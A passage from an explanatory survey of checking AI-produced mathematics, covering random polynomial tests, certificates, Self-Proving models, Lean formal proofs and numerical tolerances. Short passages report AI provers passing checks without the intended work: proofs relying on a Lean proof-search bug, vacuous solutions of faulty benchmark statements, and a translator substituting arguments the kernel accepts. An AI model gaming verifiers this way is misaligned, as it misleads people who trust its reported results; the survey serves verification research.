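A larger set of values makes the test much more reliable. Suppose the difference has degree 20 and each value is chosen at random from a set of a million integers. If the polynomials are different, one exact test misses this with a probability of at most 20/1,000,000, or 0.00002. Two independent tests both miss it with a probability of at most 0.0000000004. These probabilities depend only on the random choice of points, not on how often the model is wrong. Equal polynomials always pass the test, and a single nonzero result proves that two polynomials differ.

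The test is most useful when multiplying out would take too long. The product (x₁ + 1)(x₂ + 1)⋯(x₃₀ + 1) expands to more than a billion terms, but evaluating it at one point takes only 30 additions and 29 multiplications.

With a single variable, a program can remove the remaining doubt by testing more points. If two polynomials of degree at most 20 agree at 21 different points, they must be equal, because otherwise their difference would have more roots than its degree allows. The arcsine example in the previous section required comparing two polynomials of degree 8 under a radical sign, so nine points would have been enough to prove them equal.

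The lemma also covers some functions that aren't polynomials. If a formula contains only x, eˣ, numbers, addition and multiplication, a program can replace eˣ with a new variable y and test the result as a polynomial in x and y. This is safe because only the zero polynomial in x and y is zero everywhere when y = eˣ.

### Why other numerical checks have no such guarantee

Most numerical checks involve sines, roots and logarithms, and use floating-point arithmetic, which rounds every result to a fixed number of digits. The Schwartz–Zippel lemma doesn't apply to them because its proof relies on a polynomial's degree limiting how many zeros it has, and these functions have no such limit. For example, |x| − x is zero for every positive x, but not for any negative x.

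Two different functions can also agree almost everywhere. Suppose the function L above has x² − 4 inside and a factor of 10¹² instead of 100. Then L is negative, and so differs from |L|, only within about 0.00000045 of 2 and −2. A random point between −10 and 10 has about a 1 in 11 million chance of falling in one of these intervals. A thousand random points would almost certainly miss both, even though L is −2 and |L| is 2 at x = 2. A larger factor can make the intervals arbitrarily narrow while barely lengthening the formula.

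A check that included small integers would catch this example, but some equations have no small solutions. The smallest solution of x² − 61y² = 1 in positive integers has x = 1,766,319,049.

Rounding can make equal functions look different. The expression (x + 1)² − x² − 2x − 1 is zero for every x, but double-precision arithmetic, which keeps about 16 digits, gives −1 at x = 1,000,000,000.

Checkers therefore have to tolerate small differences, which lets some false equations pass. For example, e^(π√163) differs from the integer 262,537,412,640,768,744 by less than a trillionth. Using more points and more digits makes such mistakes less likely, but no general formula gives the remaining probability.

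### When the derivative is right but the integral is wrong

Even a correct verdict of "equal" can mislead someone who wants a definite integral. In the previous section, the antiderivative

F(x) = (2/√3)·arctan(tan(x/2)/√3)

passed the derivative check for 1/(2 + cos(x)) but gave zero for the integral from 0 to 2π. To see why it passed, let t = tan(x/2). The derivative of F is then (1 + t²)/(3 + t²). Since cos(x) = (1 − t²)/(1 + t²), the original function also equals (1 + t²)/(3 + t²). The two formulas match, so the checker is right to accept F.

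The error comes from the jump at x = π, where tan(x/2) is undefined and F drops from π/√3 to −π/√3. This drop of 2π/√3 equals the value of the integral, so it cancels the increase in F elsewhere. Comparing the derivatives at random points wouldn't reveal the problem, because they agree everywhere except at isolated points such as π.

Another antiderivative has no jumps:

G(x) = x/√3 − (2/√3)·arctan(sin(x)/(2 + √3 + cos(x)))

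G(2π) − G(0) gives the correct value, 2π/√3. F and G are equal between 0 and π but differ by 2π/√3 between π and 2π. Two antiderivatives of the same function differ by a single constant only on an interval where both are valid throughout.

A rough estimate is enough to catch the wrong value here. The function 1/(2 + cos(x)) lies between 1/3 and 1, so its integral from 0 to 2π must lie between about 2.1 and 6.3.

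### What systems do without a verdict

When a check is inconclusive, the system's designers have to decide how to treat the answer. Welleck and colleagues counted an answer as correct if SymPy timed out. They wanted to show that the 2019 network often failed, so this choice worked against their conclusion, and timeouts can't account for the failures they reported. But the rule is very generous when the network may offer 50 candidates, because one timeout can make the problem count as solved. In one experiment with 50 candidates, timeouts were so common that the team stopped counting them as correct.

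The team also left out problems with hyperbolic functions, because SymPy was bad at simplifying them and might have rejected correct answers. Simplifying the derivative and the original function separately before subtracting them reduced the number of timeouts.

Longer time limits would produce more verdicts, but checking many candidates is already slow. With a limit of one second per check, Welleck and colleagues took about 5 minutes to check one candidate for each of 3,000 problems. Checking up to 50 candidates per problem took 2¼ hours, and would have taken almost 42 hours if every check had used its full second. They remark that an answer no one can feasibly verify is incorrect for practical purposes. Someone who plans to use the answer would do better to count a timeout as incorrect than as correct.

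In *HELIOS* (Huang, 2026), a language model derives the equations for an efficient spacecraft trajectory. SymPy calculates the required derivatives independently and compares them with the model's. If they don't match, the model gets up to three chances to correct its work. For complicated cases such as solar sails, SymPy may run out of time, and the system then skips the check and relies on the model's derivation. The most complicated derivations, where a mistake is probably most likely, are therefore the most likely to go unchecked. The system later solves the equations numerically, but a solution to the wrong equations could still look successful.

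A missing verdict does less harm if the check serves only to catch mistakes along the way. Elimelech, Shalyt and Kaminer (2026), in *Catch It Where It Happens*, check a language model's equations while it is still writing its solution. Their program computes both sides of each equation at sampled values and returns "holds", "fails", "not evaluable" or "timeout". "Holds" means numerical agreement, not a formal proof.

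Only a result of "fails" interrupts the model. The program then deletes anything the model wrote after the faulty step and adds a note that the two sides don't match. After any other result, the model continues as it would have without the checker.

Elimelech and colleagues tested this on 2,700 symbolic mathematics problems, with five attempts at each. Accuracy rose from 62.4% to 68.0% for one model, from 45.2% to 48.2% for another and from 23.4% to 24.8% for a third. Each check took about 22 to 25 milliseconds of processor time. Almost all the improvement came from solutions in which the checker had found an error. The benchmark uses the same kind of numerical comparison to grade the final answers, so these accuracy figures also depend on agreement at sampled points. The checker tests each equation separately, so it can't detect when the model has misread the problem and then calculated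 correctly.

Other systems require a proof. *O-Forge* (Khaitan and Ganesh, 2025) uses a language model and Mathematica to prove inequalities, such as xy ≤ C(x log(x) + e^y) for some constant C and all x ≥ 1 and y ≥ 0. The language model suggests how to split the problem into easier cases, in this example y ≤ 2 log(x) and y > 2 log(x). Mathematica's Resolve function then tries to prove the inequality in each case.

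The system reports success only if Resolve returns "True" for every case, so a timeout never counts as a proof. But Resolve doesn't produce a proof that another program could check, so, as Khaitan and Ganesh acknowledge, users still have to trust Mathematica.

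## Certificates and formal proofs supplied with the answer

Substitution can show that an answer meets the conditions of a problem, but it cannot rule out a better one. For example, two divisions can confirm that a number is a common divisor, but not that it is the greatest one. For such problems, the solver can supply a certificate, which is extra data that lets a simple checker confirm the answer.

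### Programs that justify their output

The idea comes from efforts to catch bugs in ordinary software. In *Designing Programs That Check Their Work* (1989), Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan described checkers that test a program's answer to one input by running the program again on related inputs.

One example is a program that decides whether two networks of numbered points are the same, meaning that renumbering the points of one gives the other. To check an answer of "different", the checker picks one of the two networks at random, shuffles its numbering, and runs the program on the shuffled network and the first network. If the two originals are different, a correct program answers "same" exactly when the checker picked the first one. If they are the same, the shuffled network contains no clue about which one the checker picked, so the program's answer conflicts with the choice half the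 time. A wrong answer of "different" has less than a one in a million chance of passing 20 rounds, each with a new random choice and shuffle.

A correct program always passes this test, so a program that fails has a bug. But its original answer may still be right, because the mistake may have occurred on a shuffled network.

In *Certifying Algorithms* (2011), Ross McConnell, Kurt Mehlhorn, Stefan Näher and Pascal Schweitzer surveyed programs that output a certificate with every answer. Suppose a program has to divide a group of people into two teams so that no two friends are on the same team. If this is possible, the teams are the certificate. If it isn't, the program can output a ring with an odd number of people, each of whom is friends with the next. The teams would have to alternate around the ring, which is impossible with an odd number of people. A theorem guarantees that one of these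 two certificates always exists.

The user has to trust the checker and the theorem, but not the program that found the certificate, so that program can be a neural network.

### A certificate for the greatest common divisor

The greatest common divisor of 252 and 198 is 18, and the numbers 4 and −5 certify it. The checker does two short calculations:

252 = 14 · 18 and 198 = 11 · 18

4 · 252 − 5 · 198 = 1008 − 990 = 18

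The first line shows that 18 divides both numbers, and the second shows that no larger number does. Any number that divides 252 and 198 also divides 4 · 252 and 5 · 198, so it divides their difference, 18, and cannot be greater than 18.

Nobody can produce such a certificate for a wrong answer. The number 6 passes the first test because it divides both 252 and 198. It fails the second, which requires integers a and b such that 252a + 198b = 6. Both 252a and 198b are multiples of 18, so their sum is too, and 6 is not. The number 36 passes the second test, since 8 · 252 − 10 · 198 = 36, but fails the first because dividing 198 by 36 leaves a remainder of 18.

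The same reasoning covers every pair of positive whole numbers. A wrong answer either fails to divide at least one of the numbers or is a common divisor smaller than the greatest one. No combination of the two numbers can equal a smaller common divisor, so the checker never accepts a wrong answer. It is also complete, because Bézout's identity guarantees that the right answer has a suitable pair of coefficients.

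The Euclidean algorithm finds them. It divides repeatedly, each time using the previous remainder:

252 = 1 · 198 + 54

198 = 3 · 54 + 36

54 = 1 · 36 + 18

36 = 2 · 18

The last nonzero remainder, 18, is the greatest common divisor. Working backwards through the lines gives 18 = 54 − 36 = 4 · 54 − 198 = 4 · 252 − 5 · 198. Other certificates also work, such as 18 = −7 · 252 + 9 · 198.

### Models trained to prove their answers

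Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) trained a small transformer to supply both the divisor and its certificate. Their paper, *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, also gives a general definition of a "Self-Proving model". It later appeared at the NeurIPS machine learning conference.

The definition builds on interactive proofs, which Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced in the 1980s. A prover tries to convince a checker that y is the right answer to the problem x. The checker may ask several rounds of questions and choose some of them at random, as in the example of the two networks. People write the checker by hand rather than training it, and it has to be fast. The definition states completeness and soundness more precisely and adds verifiability:

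- Completeness: there is an honest prover that always convinces the checker of the right answer, for every problem x.
- Soundness: for every problem x and every wrong answer y, no prover can make the checker accept with a probability greater than s. This number is the soundness error.
- Verifiability: when someone draws a problem at random from a given distribution, the model gives an answer and convinces the checker of it with a probability of at least β.

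Completeness and soundness are properties of the checker and hold for every problem. Soundness holds even against a prover with unlimited computing power that knows the checker's code. Verifiability describes the model, averaged over a particular distribution of problems. On unusual problems the model may prove a smaller share of its answers, but the limit on the checker's chance of accepting a wrong answer stays the same.

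A model with verifiability β is right at least β − s of the time. To see why, we can split the accepted answers into right and wrong ones:

β ≤ P(accepted and right) + P(accepted and wrong) ≤ P(right) + s

Subtracting s from both sides gives P(right) ≥ β − s. If the checker accepts a model's answers 96% of the time and the soundness error is 1%, the model is right at least 95% of the time. The reverse doesn't hold, since a model can give right answers without being able to prove any of them.

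The probability that an accepted answer is wrong depends on how often the model is right, as well as on the soundness error. Suppose a model answers only 1% of some very hard problems correctly and always proves its correct answers. If the checker accepts 1% of the wrong answers, nearly half of the accepted answers are wrong. Repeating the check with fresh random questions lowers this probability, because three independent checks reduce a soundness error of 1% to one in a million.

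Amit and colleagues describe two ways to train such a model. Transcript Learning starts from a collection of successful proofs, which the Euclidean algorithm can supply for the divisor problem. Each training example is a single sequence, such as

252, 198, 18, 4, −5

The model learns to continue the two given numbers with the other three. Let α₁, α₂ and so on be the probabilities that it assigns to the successive symbols of the stored continuation. Their product is the probability of reproducing the whole continuation, and training follows its gradient, the direction in which changing the parameters increases it fastest:

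(α₁ · α₂ · …) · (∇log α₁ + ∇log α₂ + …)

The average of this product over all examples can't exceed the model's verifiability, because the checker accepts every stored proof. It may be lower, because the checker also accepts some proofs that differ from the stored ones, such as −7 and 9 instead of 4 and −5.

Amit and colleagues also prove that Transcript Learning works under certain simplifying assumptions, which neural networks generally don't meet. In their theorem, the sufficient number of examples grows with the square of the number of symbols the prover sends, so shorter certificates should be easier to learn.

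The other method, Reinforcement Learning from Verifier Feedback, needs no stored proofs. The model writes its own answer and certificate, and training makes that sequence more probable if the checker accepts it and changes nothing if the checker rejects it. On average, these updates follow the gradient of verifiability, so the certificate −7 and 9 counts as much as 4 and −5. But a model whose proofs all fail never improves, so Amit and colleagues start with a model already trained with Transcript Learning.

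They tested both methods on pairs of numbers up to 10,000, using a transformer with 6.3 million parameters. Following an earlier study of divisor prediction by François Charton, they wrote the numbers in base 210. They also tried a version of Transcript Learning with annotations, in which the first few steps of the Euclidean algorithm come before the coefficients. The checker ignores these steps. The table shows the results on new pairs, in percent:

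| Training | Correct | Verifiable |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8 | – |
| Transcript Learning | 98.8 | 60.3 |
| Transcript Learning, then reinforcement learning | 98.9 | 78.3 |
| Transcript Learning with annotations | 98.6 | 96.0 |

The model trained only on answers was the most accurate. At its error rate, it would get two of 1,000 pairs wrong, but nothing in its output shows which two. The annotated model would give 960 proved answers, 26 right answers without a valid proof and 14 wrong answers. It makes more mistakes, but the checker rejects all of them, and a user has to recompute only the 40 answers without a valid proof. With plain Transcript Learning, the checker would reject 397 answers, 385 of them right.

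A typical run with annotations took about 75 minutes, while the reinforcement learning run took more than a month on similar hardware.

The annotated models seem to have learned more than how to carry out the Euclidean algorithm in their written steps. A model that had learned only that would fail whenever a pair needed more steps than the annotations had room for. Amit and colleagues calculated how often pairs need too many steps, and found that all the annotated models did better than such a model could.

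Ordinary software can compute greatest common divisors directly, so the experiment mainly demonstrates the method. The definition covers much harder problems, including any yes-or-no question that a computer can settle with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. But an honest prover for such a question may need an impractical amount of time, and the training methods require a separate model for each type of problem.

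### Certificates that work in only one direction

For some yes-or-no questions, "yes" has a short certificate and "no" does not. A standard example is the satisfiability problem, which asks whether some choice of true and false values makes a logical formula true. Consider

(a or b) and (not a or b) and (a or not b)

Setting both a and b to true makes every bracket true. These two values are a complete certificate, and anyone can check them by substitution.

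If we add a fourth bracket, (not a or not b), no choice of values works. No single choice can show this, so a proof has to cover all of them. The proof here takes two steps. The first two brackets together imply that b is true, whatever the value of a. The last two imply that b is false, which is a contradiction. We could also try all four combinations, but a formula with 300 variables has more combinations than there are atoms in the observable universe.

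Programs that solve such formulas can output their reasoning as a list of steps for a separate checker, but the list may be enormous. In 2016, Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek studied ways to colour the whole numbers red and blue so that no three numbers of the same colour satisfy a² + b² = c², as 3, 4 and 5 do. They found a suitable colouring of the numbers from 1 to 7,824 that fits into less than a kilobyte, but their proof that no suitable colouring exists for the numbers from 1 to 7,825 took up about 200 terabytes. The NP versus coNP question of complexity theory is whether some other proof system has a short proof for every unsatisfiable formula.

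A negative claim can have a short proof. For example, to prove that two whole numbers have no common divisor greater than 18, it is enough to give two whole-number coefficients that combine them to make 18, because a common divisor of two numbers also divides every such combination.

The claim that a function has no elementary antiderivative also needs such a fact, because there is no formula to differentiate. For e^(x²), a theorem that goes back to Joseph Liouville in the 1830s supplies it. The theorem implies that if e^(x²) has an elementary antiderivative, then it has one of the form h·e^(x²), where h is a fraction of two polynomials. Differentiating h·e^(x²) and dividing by e^(x²) gives the condition

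h′ + 2xh = 1

No such h exists:

- If the denominator of h were zero at some real or complex point, h would become infinite there. Its derivative h′ would grow faster than 2xh near that point, so the two could not cancel and leave 1. So h must be a polynomial.
- If h is a polynomial other than zero, 2xh has a higher degree than h and h′ has a lower one. The left-hand side then has a degree of at least 1, so it can't equal 1.
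- If h is zero, the left-hand side is zero.

This argument is short enough to serve as a certificate, but a checker that only differentiates and simplifies can't verify it. The checker would also need Liouville's theorem and a way to check logical steps. Other functions may need much longer arguments, which the Risch algorithm can in principle supply.

Some true claims can't be proved from a given system of axioms. A Turing machine, a simple mathematical model of a computer, either halts or runs forever. Running it until it halts proves that it halts, but no finite run proves that it never will. A reliable system of axioms can't contain a proof of this for every machine that runs forever. If it did, a program could run any machine while searching through all possible proofs, and eventually determine whether it halts. Alan Turing showed that no program can do this for every machine.

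*At the Limits of Computability* (Dos Santos, Veeriah and colleagues, 2026) studies small machines not yet known to halt or run forever. Of the machines with two symbols and six states, 1,094 remained unresolved in August 2026. A system based on Google's Gemini models found arithmetic rules that exactly describe the behaviour of eleven machines with no earlier documented analysis, then proved the rules in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. Each proof shows that the machine halts if and only if a certain sequence of numbers ever meets a stopping condition. Nobody knows whether it does, so the proofs certify the rules but not whether the machines halt.

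### Computer-checked proofs as general certificates

A divisor certificate works for one type of problem, but a formal proof, written in a language a computer can check, can certify almost any mathematical claim. In Lean, the user writes the claim as a formal statement and then supplies a proof, usually using commands that fill in routine steps. Lean turns the result into a complete proof in its own logic. A relatively small program called the kernel then checks that every step follows the rules and that the last step is the stated theorem.

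A proof's validity does not depend on how it was found. A language model can guess thousands of times, and the kernel will reject every attempt that contains a gap. If it rejects them all, the statement may still be true.

Writing a statement formally also requires spelling out conditions that an informal check can miss. In the previous section, an antiderivative F of 1/(2 + cos(x)) passed the derivative check but gave the wrong integral from 0 to 2π because it jumps at x = π. In Lean, the statement that F has the derivative 1/(2 + cos(x)) at every x between 0 and 2π is false, so it has no valid proof. Excluding x = π makes the statement provable, but the theorem for evaluating a definite integral requires an antiderivative without jumps, so the weaker statement would not yield the wrong value.

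A user who relies on a Lean proof still has to trust several things, including that the proof has no gaps. Lean allows the word "sorry" in place of a missing proof, and it lets authors add their own axioms, statements it accepts without proof. Most of mathematics needs only three standard axioms, and a simple command lists those a theorem depends on.

The kernel that checks the proof can also have bugs. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, mentions that Lean has had a soundness bug and could well have more. A second, independently written kernel offers some protection, since both would have to make the same mistake for a false proof to pass. *Lean4Lean* (2024) presents one that can check all of mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, and runs 20% to 50% slower than the original. The paper describes soundness bugs as rare,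 but ordinary tests tend to miss them because they involve problems the developer never thought of.

The software around the kernel can fail too. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) describes a bug in versions of Lean before 4.20.0. A proof-search command could report success without producing a theorem that the kernel had checked in the usual way. At least three proofs claimed for the language model DeepSeek-Prover-V2 depended on this bug. Another command, native_decide, accepts the result of a compiled program in place of a proof, so the user has to trust the whole compiler. Compiler bugs have made it possible to "prove" false statements this way.

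According to Lean's reference manual, commands in a proof file can perform arbitrary actions on the user's computer, so the file can interfere with the check. The strongest protection the manual recommends is Comparator, a tool that takes a challenge file containing the statement, which a person should read, and a solution file containing the proof. According to a copy of the tool's instructions on Ecosyste.ms, Comparator processes both files in a restricted environment. It confirms that the solution proves the same statement with the same definitions, that it uses only permitted axioms, and that the kernel accepts it. Users can also have a second kernel check the proof, according to Reservoir, Lean's package index.

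### When the formal statement is not the intended one

None of these tools can tell whether the statement in the challenge file means what its author intended. Mickus and Petkevičius (2026), in *ProofVMM*, illustrate this with the inequality

√(ab) ≤ (a + b)/2

which holds for all real numbers a and b that are zero or greater. Suppose a language model writes the formal version with the conditions a ≥ 1 and b ≥ 1. The theorem is true and the kernel accepts its proof, but it doesn't cover a = ¼ and b = 1.

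Lean's conventions can also change the meaning of a statement. Lean assigns arbitrary values to expressions that would otherwise be undefined. Dividing by zero gives zero, as does taking the square root of a negative number. For natural numbers, 2 − 3 is zero, so "if a − b = 0, then a = b" is true for integers but false for natural numbers in Lean.

Derivatives follow the same pattern, since mathlib's derivative function returns zero wherever no derivative exists. In Lean, a function that is 0 for negative x and 1 everywhere else has derivative zero at every point, including the jump, so it would count as an antiderivative of zero although it isn't constant. A careful statement also requires the derivative to exist.

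Ammanamanchi and colleagues looked for such errors in five collections of Lean theorems widely used to test AI provers. With all their variants, the collections contained 10,318 problems, many of them duplicates. An automatic search produced 4,833 warnings, 1,518 of them about possible division by zero. A warning doesn't always mean an error, because the search may not recognize the condition that rules out zero. On one benchmark, a language model dismissed about a third of the warnings as false alarms without dismissing any confirmed errors.

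For 398 of the findings, the search also produced a certificate that the problem was faulty. Half of these came from a single benchmark, whose files let a prover cite unproved statements as facts. In 79 cases, the search found a counterexample to the supposed theorem.

One faulty problem concerned integer solutions of x² + y² − 1 = 4xy. The original text introduces u as an abbreviation for y − 2x and gives the general solution as

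x + u√3 = (2 + √3)ⁿ

This swaps x and u. The Lean version repeats the mistake and omits the definition of u, so its statement is that the equation holds for every integer u and natural number n. That is false, because x = 0, y = 1, u = 0 and n = 0 satisfy the first equation but reduce the second to 0 = 1.

Another kind of fault makes a theorem too easy. One problem required a number to be the smallest period of a sequence, but under the formal definition every sequence trivially had a smaller period, so nothing could satisfy the condition. Any conclusion follows from impossible conditions, so a prover could "solve" the problem without doing the intended mathematics.

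The two kinds of fault affect test scores in opposite directions. Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected 20 problems that were impossible to prove. Two AI provers had solved none of the faulty versions; after the corrections, one solved three and the other solved two. On another benchmark, repairing statements that were too weak lowered the provers' scores. A benchmark can contain both kinds of fault, so its score may look reasonable even if many of its problems are wrong.

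Language models can help compare a formal statement with the original text, but their judgments are not yet reliable. In one test on 92 selected problems, GPT-5.2 found 91% of the known errors, but only 24% of the errors it reported were real. Mickus and Petkevičius cite another study in which, when Gemini 3.8 Flash confirmed that a result had been formalized, it was wrong 17.9% of the time because the Lean statement was weaker than the original result. GPT-6 Sol made no such mistakes but recognized only 52.4% of the results that had been formalized.

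Mickus and Petkevičius also examined a public project that seeks faster ways to multiply large integers. Its website listed ten goals, each with its own collection of theorems, and marked five goals as proved. Three of the five proofs established the full claim, while the other two covered only fixed numerical cases of a more general result. In a separate session, the language model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash worked on an open part of the project and produced 21 theorems that the kernel accepted, but none of them advanced the proof of the target theorem.

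Mickus and Petkevičius point out that a person checking a finished proof needs to audit only the final statement and the definitions it uses. If the kernel accepts the complete proof, a strange or useless intermediate theorem can't make the final statement false.

### A Lean proof about the Fourier transform

A recent result shows what such an audit involves. The Fourier transform breaks a signal, such as a sound recording, into its frequencies. The standard method, the fast Fourier transform, takes about N log N operations for a signal with N samples. On 24 November 2026, OpenAI published a proof that, in a standard mathematical model of computation, roughly N√(log N) operations are enough and no method can do better.

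Maier (2026), in *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims*, explains the model and the formal proof. A computation consists of gates, each of which multiplies two earlier values by constants and adds the results. By the theorem, every such computation needs at least a constant times N·(log N)^(1/2) gates, and about N·(log N)^(1/2 + ε) gates are enough for any positive number ε.

Maier compared the formal statements with the paper and found that they match. The short challenge file defines a gate, the smallest number of gates that computes a transform exactly, and the Fourier transform. A mathematician can read these definitions without following the proof. The Lean proof covers both parts of the theorem, but not a further result in the paper about multiplying polynomials.

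Within a day, a blogger who writes as Ikesan had rebuilt the proof on a home computer, which took about four hours. Ikesan found no missing steps and only the three standard axioms. All 241 definitions and other items compared matched the challenge file. Ikesan also tested the comparison by changing the exponent in the statement from 1/2 to 1/3, and it rejected the altered version. The rebuild used Lean's standard kernel, so it would not have caught a bug in that kernel, and it ran outside Comparator's restricted environment.

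Even a faithful formal statement can be misread. The Lean proof supports the claim that the fast Fourier transform isn't optimal in a model that counts gates, but not that anyone has a faster program. The theorem ignores the time a real computer spends moving data and allows the constants to be arbitrarily large. With a million samples, the logarithm is roughly 20 and its square root roughly 4.5, which limits the possible saving to a factor of four or five. Maier therefore expects medical scanners and audio software to keep using the standard method.

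Many of OpenAI's other results have no formal proof. Xena counts 722 papers in the company's October 2026 release, of which around 45% came with some Lean code. A sign error has since led to the retraction of three papers without such code. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), an index of part of the release, quotes OpenAI's warning that "some of the unformalized results could have issues". Xena adds that Lean code written by AI also needs testing before a reader relies on it, and that in many cases nobody had yet tested it systematically.

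A Lean proof may also differ from the written proof it accompanies. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) argue in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* that this happened with OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. An AI system translating a written proof into Lean succeeds once Lean's kernel accepts its output. If a step in the written proof is wrong, the system can replace it with a different argument, and the kernel will not detect the change.

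This does no harm to a reader who only wants to know whether the theorem is true, as long as the formal statement is faithful. But the Lean proof doesn't guarantee that each step of the written proof is right, which matters to a reader who wants to learn from it or reuse part of it. Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no program can always resolve the ambiguities in mathematical prose correctly. That rules out a perfect automatic translator, but a mathematician can still read a short challenge file and decide whether it states the right theorem.

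## Approximate numbers, residuals and proved bounds

A formal proof establishes an exact statement, but many calculations produce a decimal number that only approximates the true value. A checker for such answers must either set a tolerance or prove a bound on the error.

### Correct within a tolerance

In *Linear algebra with transformers*, Charton (2021) tested whether the type of network that had learned to integrate could also learn to calculate with decimals. All nine tasks involved matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. Four were basic operations: swapping a matrix's rows and columns, adding two matrices, and multiplying a matrix by a vector (a list of numbers) or by another matrix.

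The other five tasks were harder. Multiplying a vector by a matrix M gives a new vector, and the inverse of M is the matrix that undoes this. An eigenvector of M is a vector that M only stretches, shrinks or flips, and its eigenvalue is the factor by which M scales it. In three of the tasks, the networks had to find inverses, eigenvalues alone, and eigenvalues with their eigenvectors. In the other two, they had to find singular values, which describe stretching in a similar way, both alone and with their associated directions.

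Charton filled the matrices with random numbers between −10 and 10 and rounded every number to three significant digits. In one of the encodings, the network reads 3.14 as the five symbols +, 3, 1, 4 and E−2, which stand for 314 · 10⁻². Its answers also have only three significant digits, so they can rarely be exact.

He therefore counted a prediction P as correct if it was close enough to the true answer O. Let ‖A‖ be the sum of the absolute values of all the numbers in A. For a tolerance τ, such as 5%, the condition is

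‖P − O‖ < τ‖O‖

Suppose the true eigenvalues are 10, 5 and 0.1, which add up to 15.1, and the network predicts 10, 5 and −0.1. The total error is 0.2, or 1.3% of 15.1, so the prediction counts as correct at a tolerance of 2%, even though the last eigenvalue has the wrong sign. In mechanics, the signs of such eigenvalues can determine whether an equilibrium is stable, so a prediction within the tolerance could still lead to the wrong conclusion about stability.

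For inverses, eigenvectors and the full singular value decomposition, the test substitutes the prediction into the equations that a correct answer satisfies. For example, a correct inverse P of a matrix M satisfies PM = I, where I is the identity matrix, so the test measures how far PM is from I.

Swapping rows and columns needs no arithmetic, and the networks did it exactly in at least 99% of cases. The table shows the percentage accuracy on the other tasks, and each row shows results for a single network. The matrices are 4 × 4 in the last two rows and 5 × 5 in the others.

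| Task | 5% tolerance | 2% | 1% | 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Matrix times vector | 100 | 100 | 99.9 | 99.5 |
| Matrix times matrix | 100 | 100 | 100 | 99.9 |
| Eigenvalues | 100 | 100 | 99.8 | 93.7 |
| Eigenvalues and eigenvectors | 93.5 | 87.4 | 67.5 | 11.8 |
| Inverse | 90.0 | 81.8 | 60.0 | 24.7 |
| Singular values | 100 | 99.8 | 86.7 | 39.8 |
| Singular value decomposition | 98.9 | 95.7 | 75.3 | 6.3 |

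The tolerance hardly affects the scores for addition and multiplication, but the network for eigenvectors usually succeeds at a loose tolerance and usually fails at a tight one. The tolerance can also change which network scores higher. Another network for eigenvectors scored 97.0% at a tolerance of 5%, ahead of the one in the table, but only 31.2% at 1% and 0.6% at 0.5%.

Rounding makes some tolerance unavoidable when checking approximate numbers. When the correct answer is a whole number, though, tolerance can lead a grader to accept a wrong answer, such as 10,001 for 10,000.

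### What the wrong predictions get right

In a follow-up, *What is my math transformer doing?*, Charton (2022) looked at the failures. He gave a network 50,000 random symmetric matrices and asked for their eigenvalues and eigenvectors. Its full answer was right within 5% for 92.0% of the matrices. It predicted the eigenvalues to within 1% for 99.9%, so they were almost always right even when the full answer was wrong. The eigenvectors had the correct length of 1, to within 1%, in 98.9% of cases.

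Weaker networks showed the same pattern. One that Charton stopped halfway through training solved only 70% of the problems, and one for 6 × 6 matrices solved 43%. Both still got the eigenvalues right to within 1% in 99.6% of cases.

Most of the failures had one cause. The eigenvectors of a symmetric matrix should be perpendicular, but in 90% of the failures at least one angle was off by more than 0.03 radians, or about 1.7 degrees. The condition number detects this error. It is the largest factor by which a matrix stretches any vector, divided by the smallest, and it equals 1 for a matrix of perpendicular vectors of length 1. It was below 1.045 for 99.94% of the correct predictions and above 1.045 for 96.7% of the failures.

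On these figures, a rule that accepts predictions with a condition number below 1.045 would pass about 46,100 of the 50,000, including about 130 wrong ones. The rule is a good filter but not a sound checker, because it would accept the identity matrix, whose condition number is exactly 1, as the set of eigenvectors for every matrix. Charton notes that such rules have little practical use in linear algebra, where a few matrix multiplications check the answer directly.

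In *Learning the greatest common divisor*, Charton (2023) later found an even more regular pattern, in which small transformers gradually learn a list of whole numbers and answer with the largest one that divides both inputs. When the greatest common divisor isn't on the list, the answer is wrong but is still a common divisor, so it would pass the two divisions described in the previous section but fail the rest of the certificate.

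### Small residuals and large errors

The residual is what is left over when someone puts an approximate answer into the equation it should satisfy. The error is the distance between that answer and the true one. We can compute the residual without knowing the true answer, so it is tempting to treat it as a measure of the error. Consider these two equations:

x + y = 2

x + 1.0001y = 2.0001

The answer x = 2, y = 0 satisfies the first equation exactly. In the second it gives 2 instead of 2.0001, a residual of 0.0001. But the solution is x = 1, y = 1, so each number is off by 1, which is 10,000 times the residual.

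On a graph, the two equations are almost the same line. A point can therefore be very close to both lines and still be far from where they cross. The inverse of the matrix of coefficients shows how much a residual can grow:

| | |
|---|---|
| 10,001 | −10,000 |
| −10,000 | 10,000 |

Multiplying this matrix by the residuals (0, 0.0001) gives (−1, 1), the correction that turns (2, 0) into (1, 1). The absolute values in the first row add up to 20,001, so the error in x or y is at most 20,001 times the larger residual. To be sure of an error below 0.0005, we need residuals below about 0.000000025.

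It can also happen that the error is small and the residual large. If we round this inverse to three significant digits, 10,001 becomes 10,000 and nothing else changes. The total error is 1 out of 40,001, or 0.0025%. But the rounded matrix has no inverse at all, and multiplying it by the original matrix gives

| | |
|---|---|
| 0 | −1 |
| 0 | 1 |

instead of the identity. Relative to the size of the identity, that is a residual of 100%.

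This explains most of the failures in Charton's experiment with inverses. On 10,000 new matrices, he measured the same predictions in both ways:

| Measure | 5% tolerance | 2% | 1% | 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual (distance from PM to I) | 89.6 | 81.7 | 59.1 | 23.7 |
| Error (distance from P to the true inverse) | 98.2 | 96.0 | 92.3 | 84.5 |

At a tolerance of 0.5%, the network was right 84.5% of the time by one measure and 23.7% by the other. Both figures are correct, but the error is more useful for knowing the entries of the inverse, and the residual is more useful for undoing a multiplication by M.

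The condition number of M predicts which inverses will fail. It was below 51.5 for 98% of the correct predictions and above 51.5 for 98% of the failures. (For the two equations above, it is about 40,000.) Charton points out that a high condition number limits any numerical method that works with so few digits, including conventional ones.

### Enclosures and interval arithmetic

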